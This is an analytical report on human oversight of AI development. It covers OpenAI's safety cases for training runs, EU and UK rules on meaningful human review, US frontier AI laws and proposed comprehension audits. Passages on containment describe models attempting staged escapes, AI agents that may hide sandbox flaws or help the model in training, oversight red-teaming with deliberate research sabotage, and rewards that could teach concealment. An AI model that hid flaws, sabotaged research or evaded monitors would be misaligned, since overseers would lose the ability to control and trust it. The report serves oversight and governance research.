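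Staff also have to respond properly to alarms, so the approver would want the results of drills, including some at night, and the number of false alarms. Staff who dismiss twenty false alarms a day may become careless about a real one, as Anthropic's testers did about dangerous commands late in a session. The model changes during training, so the case needs an expiry point. If the testers used a snapshot from the first week, the approval might hold until the model's hacking scores rise by an agreed amount. Training would then pause until new tests were done.

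Finally, before the tests begin, someone should write down which results would lead to a refusal. If nobody has set a pass mark and the monitors catch 96 of 100 staged escapes, people who want the run to continue will probably decide that 96 is good enough.

An approver could check all of these points without understanding the training recipe. The case might correctly show that the company can contain the model, but nobody would necessarily know why the model was improving or what else the training was changing. OpenAI's guidelines therefore don't replace the understanding that the 2025 workshop asked for.

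### The developer as author and judge

Under OpenAI's proposal, the senior managers reviewing each safety case would include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each could veto the run, IT之家 reports. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. Colleagues would also write "pre-mortems", in which they imagine the run has gone wrong and explain how.

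This arrangement names the approvers and lets each of them refuse, which is more than most approvals in AI development do. But they all work for the company that wants the model, and at least the research manager's career depends on producing it. The head of safety may also be less independent than the title suggests. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, reports that OpenAI merged safety and research in 2026 under a vice-president who reports to the chief research officer. Requiring three people to approve also adds little if they all read the same summary.

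One reasonable reply is that outsiders could hardly write the case, because nobody outside OpenAI knows its training systems as well as the people who built them. Working for the company also doesn't make a person indifferent to risk. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A written case with named approvers also gives investigators something to examine after an accident.

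These replies justify letting the developer write the case, but not judge it alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies' secrecy makes their safety claims hard to verify. Outside reviewers can help. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found several flaws in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, which embedded evaluators could do.

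Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's full list would be a great improvement if the company really carried it out, but would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. Someone outside the company could hold a veto too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a developer's proposal for private assessors and points out that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, a government body could be faster and more independent. A government body seems the better option for training runs, since private assessors paid by the developers would have a reason to be lenient.

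The other objection is that AI systems would supply much of the evidence. OpenAI uses AI agents to attack its sandboxes, AI monitors to watch its models and automated graders to score them, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. If these AI systems share a fault with the model in training, or act to help it succeed, the approver may see a case that looks complete but is wrong.

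People can't do this work alone at the necessary scale, so they need evidence from AI that they can check. If an agent reports a way out of the sandbox, an engineer can try it. If it works, the flaw is real, whatever the agent's motives. A report that the agent found no way out is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have been incompetent or have held something back. Yet a safety case for containment depends mostly on reports like this. Testers can strengthen them by hiding a few known flaws in the sandbox and counting how many the agents report. If the agents report nine out of ten, their failure to find anything else is some evidence that the sandbox is secure, though an agent that recognised the planted flaws could report those and conceal any others.

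### From September's proposal to November's rules

By 18 November, the company had put part of its proposal into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it advances from research to internal use, and again before release. This closes a gap in the September guidelines, which covered only RL training. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear whether either body sees every decision.

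OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They argue that common standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind their competitors. OpenAI had paused its own training without knowing whether others followed comparable standards, so a shared rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of refusing a training run or release.

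Altman and Brockman also concede that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. But their proposed criteria for the first level centre on whether developers can monitor the model, which is a weaker requirement than understanding it. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own perplexity values, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do, so OpenAI could end up measuring when its model reaches a level and judging whether its own safeguards suffice.

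## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

OpenAI's managers judge for themselves whether a safety case is good enough. A European bank that lets software refuse loans has less freedom, because the legal consequences depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out how to tell real human decisions from token ones, mostly in disputes over credit, work and benefits.

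### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision, such as the refusal of a loan, that is "based solely on automated processing" and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

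Under the official European guidance on the article, a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output and has no actual influence on the result. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the article just by having an employee click "confirm" at the end of the process. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

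A decision that fails this test counts as automated. That isn't an offence in itself, but the organisation then needs one of the exceptions and owes the affected person the safeguards. AI companies could use this idea in their own statistics. Under a rule like Article 22's, work that Claude led at Anthropic would count as fully automated if the supervisor accepted it without any real influence on it.

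The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, later said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A high approval rate alone is little evidence of token review. The ICO added that reviewers need authority to override the system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so.

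### When the score is the decision

The SCHUFA judgment of the EU's highest court (CJEU, 2023) dealt with a different way of hiding an automated decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the basis of that information, it told her the score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

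The German court that referred the case was concerned that, if the lender's refusal were the only decision, OQ couldn't get the additional explanation from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give it because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The CJEU closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. According to the referring court, lenders refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Where a lender draws so strongly on a score, calculating it is already an automated decision under Article 22. Since that decision came before the lender's staff took part, the CJEU did not have to ask how carefully they had read OQ's application.

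The reasoning in SCHUFA would be a problem for a research team that lets an agent rank forty training recipes and nearly always adopts the first, because the ranking would count as the decision no matter who signs off afterwards.

Still, frequent agreement is imperfect evidence of influence. Suppose 100 applicants have low scores and the lender refuses 97 of them. If its staff would have refused 95 without seeing the scores, the scores changed few outcomes. If they would have refused only 40, the scores changed at least 57. An AI developer could tell these cases apart by asking reviewers to judge some changes before they see the agent's recommendation.

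### The British definition

In the UK, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament moved the regulators' test into statute but did not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can also declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or don't involve meaningful human involvement, so the standard for a class of decisions could change without new evidence about how well people review them.

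The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision that an officer accepts after four seconds would therefore not count as entirely automated. The Beijing red line is a little stricter because a person must actually give the approval.

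The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (draft, March 2026) gives more detail on the general test for human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer also needs suitable training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. For example, an HR manager who examines the clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness meets the test, even if software flagged the employee.

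These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks don't suffice, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers finish long before the system processes a particular person's case. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the draft as open to consultation and as preparation for a statutory code of practice, so the criteria may change.

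The Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The ICO's list does not include this requirement. A reviewer who looks only at the algorithm's inputs may catch a miscalculation, but is unlikely to notice that the software ignored something important.

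In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority found a complete absence of human intervention, so it did not have to decide whether a token review would be enough, or how much review is. The fine came six years after a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, a delay that would leave a question about an AI training run long out of date.

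### Article 14: understanding, overriding and stopping

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be free not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The European Commission's *Article 14* also includes the power to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". This power goes beyond refusing a single result, and the GDPR has no counterpart to it.

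When a biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching faces, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, although there are exceptions.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Let *p* be the share of false matches that each of them misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same matches. Both of them miss a false match with probability

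*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent do. The word "separately" is important because a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match may not look very hard.

Effective oversight is easier to require than to check. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but can't tell from the system's design whether a tired employee will stay aware of automation bias at the end of a shift. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) gives human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

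There will be little practical experience for some time. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, National Law Review reports. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same two dates for human oversight.

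### Can people do what the law assigns to them?

In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argued that people often cannot do the oversight that policies assign to them. If he is right, the problem extends well beyond Europe. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, citing Green's earlier work, reports that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, among others, already have requirements similar to Europe's but less specific.

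*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that oversight might fail because accurate systems encourage automation bias, which makes more capable systems harder to supervise. Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, so the post goes too far in claiming that the article does not acknowledge such difficulties. However, overseers who know about the bias can still be subject to it.

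The effect on safety is less simple than the post implies. Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong and *c* the share of these errors that the overseer catches. The share of errors that remain is

*e*(1 − *c*).

Suppose a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its overseer catches half of the errors, leaving an error rate of 5 per cent. A better system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but its overseer has grown complacent and catches only a tenth of the errors, leaving 0.9 per cent. The second arrangement is safer overall, even though the supervision is worse. But the overseer now reduces the error rate by 0.1 percentage points instead of five. If one of the remaining errors could be catastrophic, this overseer is a weak last safeguard for a law to rely on.

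A common reply to this kind of criticism is that organisations set up oversight badly and that better design and accountability can help. The experiments with more informative permission prompts support the claim about design. Accountability is less certain to help because, as Sterz and colleagues noted, it can discourage overrides.

Regulators could accept both the criticism and the reply by requiring evidence that overseers catch errors. A company that relied on human review would have to test its reviewers with planted errors and report the results, rather than only show training records and a working stop button.

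### Why these laws miss most AI development

Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the AI Act would normally apply to the researcher at the invented company who approves a training recipe. Article 22 covers decisions about particular people, such as loan applicants or drivers, and approving a recipe is not such a decision. Article 14 covers the oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, while they are in use. A coding agent that proposes changes to training is not a listed high-risk use merely because the next model may be dangerous. The AI Act also exempts much research and development done before a system reaches the market, which is when AI systems help build their successors.

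The ICO has begun to consider agents more broadly, and in October 2026 it asked organisations how they manage the data protection risks of AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator wants an agent's autonomy to be a deliberate choice, with guardrails, permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. It also mentions human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging practice, and suggests giving every agent a registered owner and a set purpose. AI developers could use the same controls. But the ICO is concerned with what agents do with personal data, and an agent can make a training recipe worse without using any personal data.

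American laws on frontier AI do cover activity inside AI companies. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model circumvents internal oversight. They must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use and periodically send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Self-improvement experiments are internal use, so the law can cover them before any release.

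Hyperdimensional's February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* describes New York's RAISE Act as very similar. The essay relays the criticisms that these laws let developers choose their own safeguards and contain no mechanism for proactively verifying that developers follow their own plans. If those criticisms are right, whether a person must approve a change to the next model depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. It is much easier to catch a company breaking a promise to carefully review every training recipe than a promise of "appropriate human oversight," so developers have a reason to be vague.

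*Hyperdimensional* defends the first feature because nobody yet knows what the best safeguards are and officials might choose bad ones. It is more critical of the lack of verification, and proposes private auditing under public supervision, as with company accounts, where auditors' fees average less than 0.1 per cent of a public company's revenue. That figure comes from an analysis by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, checked quickly against search results, so it is only a rough guide. At that rate, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would pay less than $10 million. Such an audit could show that the company held every review it had promised, but auditors would also have to examine the reviews themselves to judge their quality.

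*The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors may already face liability under corporate law through the duty of oversight in Delaware, whose law governs many American companies. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings material risks to their attention. For self-improving AI, the essay recommends that directors ask management whether the system can change its own code or training procedures without human review of each material change, and whether the company can reconstruct those changes later. It also recommends approval gates, sandboxes and logs that nobody can alter. The officer who approved the training plans could also face liability.

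The argument is untested, since no court has applied the doctrine to self-improving AI. The essay stresses that plaintiffs must show bad faith, and that Delaware's courts dismissed claims over the SolarWinds cyberattack because the plaintiffs had not shown it. The duty is also mainly to stay informed, so a board that received regular reports of signed approvals, and no warning of problems with them, might well have met it even if the researchers had signed without reading.

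*When AI Runs Itself*, an article in National Law Review, proposes a rule much closer to the Beijing red line. Firms would have to document human approval before they let a model modify itself or build its successor. A named senior person would answer for each highly autonomous system, with the authority to pause it and enough understanding to know when to do so. This follows financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their automated systems. The proposal gives one person authority, understanding and responsibility, as the tracing condition requires, but it doesn't specify how much that person must know about each change.

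### The guidance's test and a change to a training run

The hypothetical training recipe, which rewards shorter reasoning, shows how far the existing legal test would go if a legislature extended it to AI development.

| What the ICO's draft asks for | What it would require here | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A review while the outcome can still change | The researcher decides before training starts | Whether changes that the agent makes during the run need their own reviews |
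| Influence, discretion and authority | The researcher can reject or amend the recipe | Whether this is enough when many small changes add up |
| Training to understand the system | The researcher knows how the agent works and where it fails | Whether "the system" includes the future model |
| Attention to the relevant data and factors | The researcher looks behind the agent's summary | Which code, logs and discarded recipes are relevant |

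Under this test, when the researcher clicks "approve" after four seconds, the change clearly counts as automated because the researcher assessed nothing. This improves on the Beijing wording, under which the click is an explicit human approval.

In a harder case, a researcher spends an hour on the code, notices the new reward and checks that the programming scores are real. The researcher has the authority to refuse but approves the recipe, not knowing that the safety staff depend on the model's reasoning. The approval may well pass under the ICO's draft, because the researcher considered the data behind the agent's proposal. It probably fails under the Dutch guidance, because the safety staff's work is a relevant factor that was not among the agent's inputs. But someone assessing a loan application has a fairly good idea of which other factors might matter, such as a new job or an error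 in the records, while nobody has a comparable list for a training recipe.

The ICO's draft is more definite about approvals given in advance. It distinguishes a system that applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, from one that makes its own evaluation, such as whether someone is a suitable tenant. If the researcher orders the agent to pause training whenever the error rate doubles, the agent is applying a human decision, but if the researcher lets it choose how to adjust the rewards within certain limits, the agent is deciding. Setting those limits would then count as human involvement no more than designing the system does, so someone would have to review every adjustment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept more distant control than this. A company with thousands of agents could hardly comply with the ICO's version.

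A developer might comply if only significant decisions needed review, as in data protection law. The UK Information Commissioner's Office judges significance by a decision's effect on matters such as a person's money, work, health and housing. A training recipe may affect no one for months and then affect everyone who uses the model, so someone would have to predict which changes will matter before deciding which to review.

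Data protection law also depends on people noticing that a decision has affected them. OQ knew she had been refused a loan, and Uber's drivers knew they could no longer work, and their complaints led to the investigations. If a researcher approves the recipe too quickly, the first people to notice may be safety staff at the company that approved it, when the next model's reasoning has become too short for them to learn anything from it.

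## Comprehension audits: stopping work that no human can explain

A company can question the researcher to find out whether they understood the recipe, without waiting for the next model. Bodkin and colleagues built a procedure around this in October 2026. They hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, so a developer that wants to respect the Beijing red line must be able to show that its people understand what they approve. In a comprehension audit, outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. If nobody can explain the work, the company has to stop using it until somebody can.

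### How an audit runs

The auditors examine *contributions*. A contribution is a meaningful unit of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It could be a new dataset, an experiment's conclusions or a change to a training recipe, and it may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, including what agents did. The auditors would therefore ask about a recipe as a whole, even if it came from twenty small changes that people approved separately.

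Ideally, the auditors are embedded evaluators with the same technical knowledge as the staff, and the company onboards them like new engineers. They have a set number of audits to use each period. They choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or new, or because the figures look worrying, for example when a team's output has tripled but it writes fewer review comments. Before each audit, they read the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They may use AI tools to navigate this material, but they have to conduct the examination from their own understanding.

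Sometimes the auditors conclude from the preparation that the team knows its work or that the risk is low, and they write a short report instead of calling a meeting. They can't do this with contributions drawn at random, because skipping the meeting for some of those would bias the statistics.

The team learns of the audit only when the auditors ask for a meeting. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can insist on others who did much of the work. The meeting must happen before anyone has time to learn what they didn't already understand, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify a number of days. If the company misses the deadline, the contribution goes on hold until the meeting happens.

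The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Staff may use an AI assistant to pull up a file, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must disclose anything they have learned since they finished the work, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up on the answers.

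Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team lead describes the software well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead wrongly replies that the software excludes it. The code actually fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could be ranked best using scores for tests it was never given. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every pull request. The example shows why follow-up questions matter, but it is invented, so it is not evidence that real auditors would find such gaps.

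### How much people have to understand

The depth of understanding that the auditors require depends on the subject.

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings, the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internals, the root causes of its behaviour |

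At least one contributor must be able to answer any question that calls for deep understanding. At least one must show that they gave the findings and analysis due consideration. Nobody has to know more about the model's internals than the industry does.

A team whose members each understand only their own part can therefore pass, although it doesn't meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a stricter standard for groups, whose members must also be able to find and combine each other's expertise, examine their disagreements and keep doing so as people leave. Auditors could check for this with questions that no single specialist can answer, such as whether the new reward weakens a test that the safety argument relies on.

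A team can understand its work and still get it wrong. In a second invented example, an engineer sees a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. When asked, the engineer can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes the audit, because the engineer knows what was done and what remains unexplained. Bodkin and colleagues treat the omission as an error of scientific judgment, which calls for advice rather than a failing grade. They want a failed audit to show only that a team no longer understands its work, and they want staff to have no reason to hide mistakes. As a result, a team can pass an audit of work that is wrong, or that it knows to be dangerous.

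The researcher who approved the invented training recipe after four seconds would fail at the first question about its rewards. A researcher who spent an hour on the code but didn't know that the safety staff read the model's reasoning would be harder to grade, because they could explain both the reward and the programming scores. An auditor who asked what else depends on the length of the reasoning would expose the gap and could call it critical, but an auditor who also didn't know that the safety staff read it wouldn't think to ask. The grade depends on how well the auditors know the company, which is a good reason for their long introduction to it.

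### What a failure stops

A gap in a less important part results in a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing the gap. One critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers on something central, leads to a failure. The contributors then stop developing the contribution, and the company may not release any system that depends on it, even for internal testing. An executive becomes responsible for the remedy, and the restrictions end once the auditors have verified it. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

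Such a refusal is much harder to get around than a rejected pull request. However, an audit will often come after someone has approved the work. If the company has already trained a model with the recipe, a failed audit keeps the model out of use, but the money is spent and the managers will badly want the remedy to succeed. It is less clear whether a training run in progress would have to stop. The auditors are supposed to receive advance notice of large runs, so they could examine the recipe before training starts. It would make sense to always require this for the company's largest runs.

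Only the company can enforce a failing grade. Its heads of research and engineering are accountable for keeping to the restrictions, and the auditors monitor whether they do. The auditors can't themselves stop anyone from using a recipe, even if they find that nobody understands it.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. One that the auditors choose at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and if the outcomes are independent, *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *p* of meeting at least one failure is therefore

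*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Rearranging gives (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

If 25 per cent of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, *n* is −4.605 / −0.2877, or 16.01, so they need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give the same figure and consider it a modest quarterly budget. If only 1 per cent would fail, *n* is −4.605 / −0.01005, or 458.2, so they need 459. The first three rows of the table are from the proposal, and the last follows from the formula.

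| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of at least one failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues expect two full-time auditors to manage about two audits a week. At that pace, 17 audits take about two months and 459 take more than four years. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company's staff have widely lost track of their work, the threat that concerns Bodkin and colleagues, but they will probably miss a rare lapse. If 1 per cent of contributions would fail, 17 audits have only a 16 per cent chance of finding a failure. A clean record is also weak evidence, because even if 16 per cent of contributions would fail, all 17 audits would still pass about one time in twenty.

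When humans can explain almost all of the work, the rare exception may still be the training recipe for the next model. Bodkin and colleagues therefore rely on auditors in such cases to choose well which work to check, rather than to sample it at random.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but they probably cluster. A team under deadline pressure, for example, may understand hardly any of its recent work. Clustering does little harm if the auditors draw each contribution separately from the whole company. However, they might save time by examining several from the same team, which makes them more likely to miss failures elsewhere. Suppose a quarter of the teams understand none of their work, the others understand all of theirs, and the 17 audits cover only five teams. The chance of finding a failure is then 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent instead of 99.

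The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they encounter, but nobody knows what share they actually recognise. If they recognise only 60 per cent, a true failure rate of 25 per cent looks like 15 per cent, and they need 29 audits.

Audits might also work as a deterrent. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But if a company completes 1,000 contributions a quarter, 17 random audits cover fewer than 2 per cent of them. The proposal also forbids punishing anyone for a failure. That leaves only the embarrassment of holding up a colleague's release, and it is unclear whether that would make a busy engineer read the code.

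### Objections and replies

Bodkin and colleagues argue that staff could pass even though nobody fully understands neural networks, because they only have to explain what they built and how they tested it, not why the trained network behaves as it does. This argument is convincing for most engineering work. But some of the exempted questions matter greatly for safety, such as whether a reward for shorter reasoning would teach the model to conceal its intentions. The exemption also ties the standard to whatever the industry knows. If researchers everywhere came to depend on AI systems to explain their models, they would know less themselves, and the standard would require less of them.

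Auditors may depend on the developer for money or access, which gives them a reason to approve a release. The proposed remedies are a review board, a ban on auditing one's own work and, best of all, mandatory audits by someone the developer didn't choose. Bodkin and colleagues admit that few organisations have the expertise, and that these have few possible clients, all of whom take part voluntarily. METR's work at Anthropic showed how much the terms of access matter. A comprehension auditor would face even more pressure, because a failing grade delays a product, while a critical report mostly embarrasses the company.

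An engineer with two days' notice could cram for the audit by having an AI tutor explain the whole contribution. Bodkin and colleagues rely on the short notice, follow-up questions and written records to counter this, and missing records count against the team. Cramming is a relatively harmless way to cheat, since an engineer who learns over a weekend how the recipe works may then notice what is wrong with it. But it makes the audit less accurate, because the company will seem to have understood its work all along.

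Competition is the most serious of these problems. A developer whose rivals skip the audits loses time, and it could give in to that pressure by narrowing what counts as a contribution or grading more leniently. Bodkin and colleagues point to the auditors' independence, publicity and the leaders' interest in knowing what their company is building. They are also encouraged by Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit embedded evaluators, although neither company has promised to let those evaluators test what its staff understand. They concede that binding rules for all competitors would be the strongest protection.

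They are probably right, because the audits would take more staff time than they estimate. They put the company's share of 22 audits at about 150 hours, nearly all of it in meetings. That leaves out the much longer time staff would need to understand their work before approving it. If Anthropic's researchers receive about ten days' worth of results every working day, as Cotra guessed, either most of those results would have to wait or staff would fail many of the audits. The proposal is meant to hold up work in this way, but a company in a race has strong reason to avoid that.

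### An untested proposal

Nobody had tried a comprehension audit at a frontier company when the proposal came out, and no developer seems to have announced a pilot since. Bodkin and colleagues have planned a pilot in which two outside auditors would spend two weeks getting to know a company and then about three months on 22 audits. The audits would take roughly 1,000 hours, or 45 each. If a tenth of the company's contributions would fail an audit, the auditors would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The company would respond to the findings but wouldn't have to stop any work.

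The two auditors would grade separately, and the pilot would count as a success on this point if they agreed at least 90 per cent of the time. That threshold is easy to meet if nearly every team deserves a pass, because two auditors who pass everybody agree perfectly. The pilot should therefore report separately how often they agree about the gaps. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that if the auditors find few gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understand their work or the audit can't detect that they don't.

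A company could test these explanations by asking some engineers to present another team's contribution as their own after a day of preparation with an AI assistant, without telling the auditors which teams were doing so. If the auditors passed most of the impostors, a pass would be weak evidence that a team understood its work. The company would have to falsify the contribution history, which auditors normally check, but this seems worthwhile to learn whether the audit works.

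### Testing the person, measuring the process or slowing it down

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also want to test people without AI assistance. Their tests would measure a person's ability to oversee, whereas an audit tests knowledge of one contribution. Their Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the least understanding that someone in a given role needs for oversight to be real. The person must be able to find unsupported steps in fluent output, rebuild the reasoning when the system fails, and recognise when to halt or call for help. Strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another. Software engineers might have to diagnose bugs that a tester has inserted, or trace the causes of a past incident. Comprehension auditors could borrow such tasks, which are harder to rehearse than an explanation.

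When someone falls below the threshold, Lin and colleagues say the institution should redesign the work, change the role or give the responsibility to people who can carry it. Otherwise the approver is there only to take the blame. They don't give a numerical threshold. They argue, without experimental evidence, that oversight tends to collapse suddenly because a good AI system masks its users' loss of understanding until something unusual happens. That is plausible, but it only explains why a company would discover the loss suddenly. The understanding may have been declining steadily for years, in which case regular tests could catch the decline early.

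Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which are relevant to approval. One is a survey about major decisions, such as launching a training run, with questions such as whether people adopted an AI system's recommendation without significant changes. A company could build this survey into the sign-off. Another metric uses software to record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output. A third is a list of what agents may do with each level of human approval, or with none. A fourth is oversight red-teaming, in which the company orders an AI system to sabotage research in an isolated copy of its working environment and counts how many attempts the company's safeguards catch.

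These metrics can cover far more of a company's work than 17 audits, but none measures what people understand. For example, automated monitors could catch every act of sabotage at a company even if its staff couldn't explain any of its recipes. Chan and colleagues also don't set a value at which work must stop. Metrics and audits work well together because auditors can use the metrics to decide where to look, then check whether the metrics track understanding.

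In *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, Lifland and three colleagues suggest ways the American government could slow frontier development. They spent about a week on the ideas and call them tentative. One option would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI R&D until perhaps nine months after it finished training.

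Both rules could make understanding easier, but neither requires it. A company could obey both while its researchers approved recipes without reading them. The invented company's researchers spent ten hours a week reviewing changes that needed sixty. If a cap on computing power cut the number of changes by nine tenths, they could examine all of them in the time they already spend. The delay would give people nine months to study a model before it worked on its successor. A company could waste that time or lay off its reviewers, so an audit would still be useful.

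The AI Futures Project's ideal regime is a legal limit on risk, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk. Those assessors could treat a recipe that nobody understands as a risk in itself, but the proposal doesn't oblige them to.

### Can AI review replace human understanding?

On one view, requiring people to understand what agents write is like requiring programmers to read the machine code their compilers produce. People would instead choose the goals, and AI reviewers would check the work.

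A company bound by a comprehension rule might also have to give up a better training method, conceivably even a safer one, because nobody could explain it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a system whose advantage comes from reasoning that people can't follow loses that advantage when it has to reason in terms they can.

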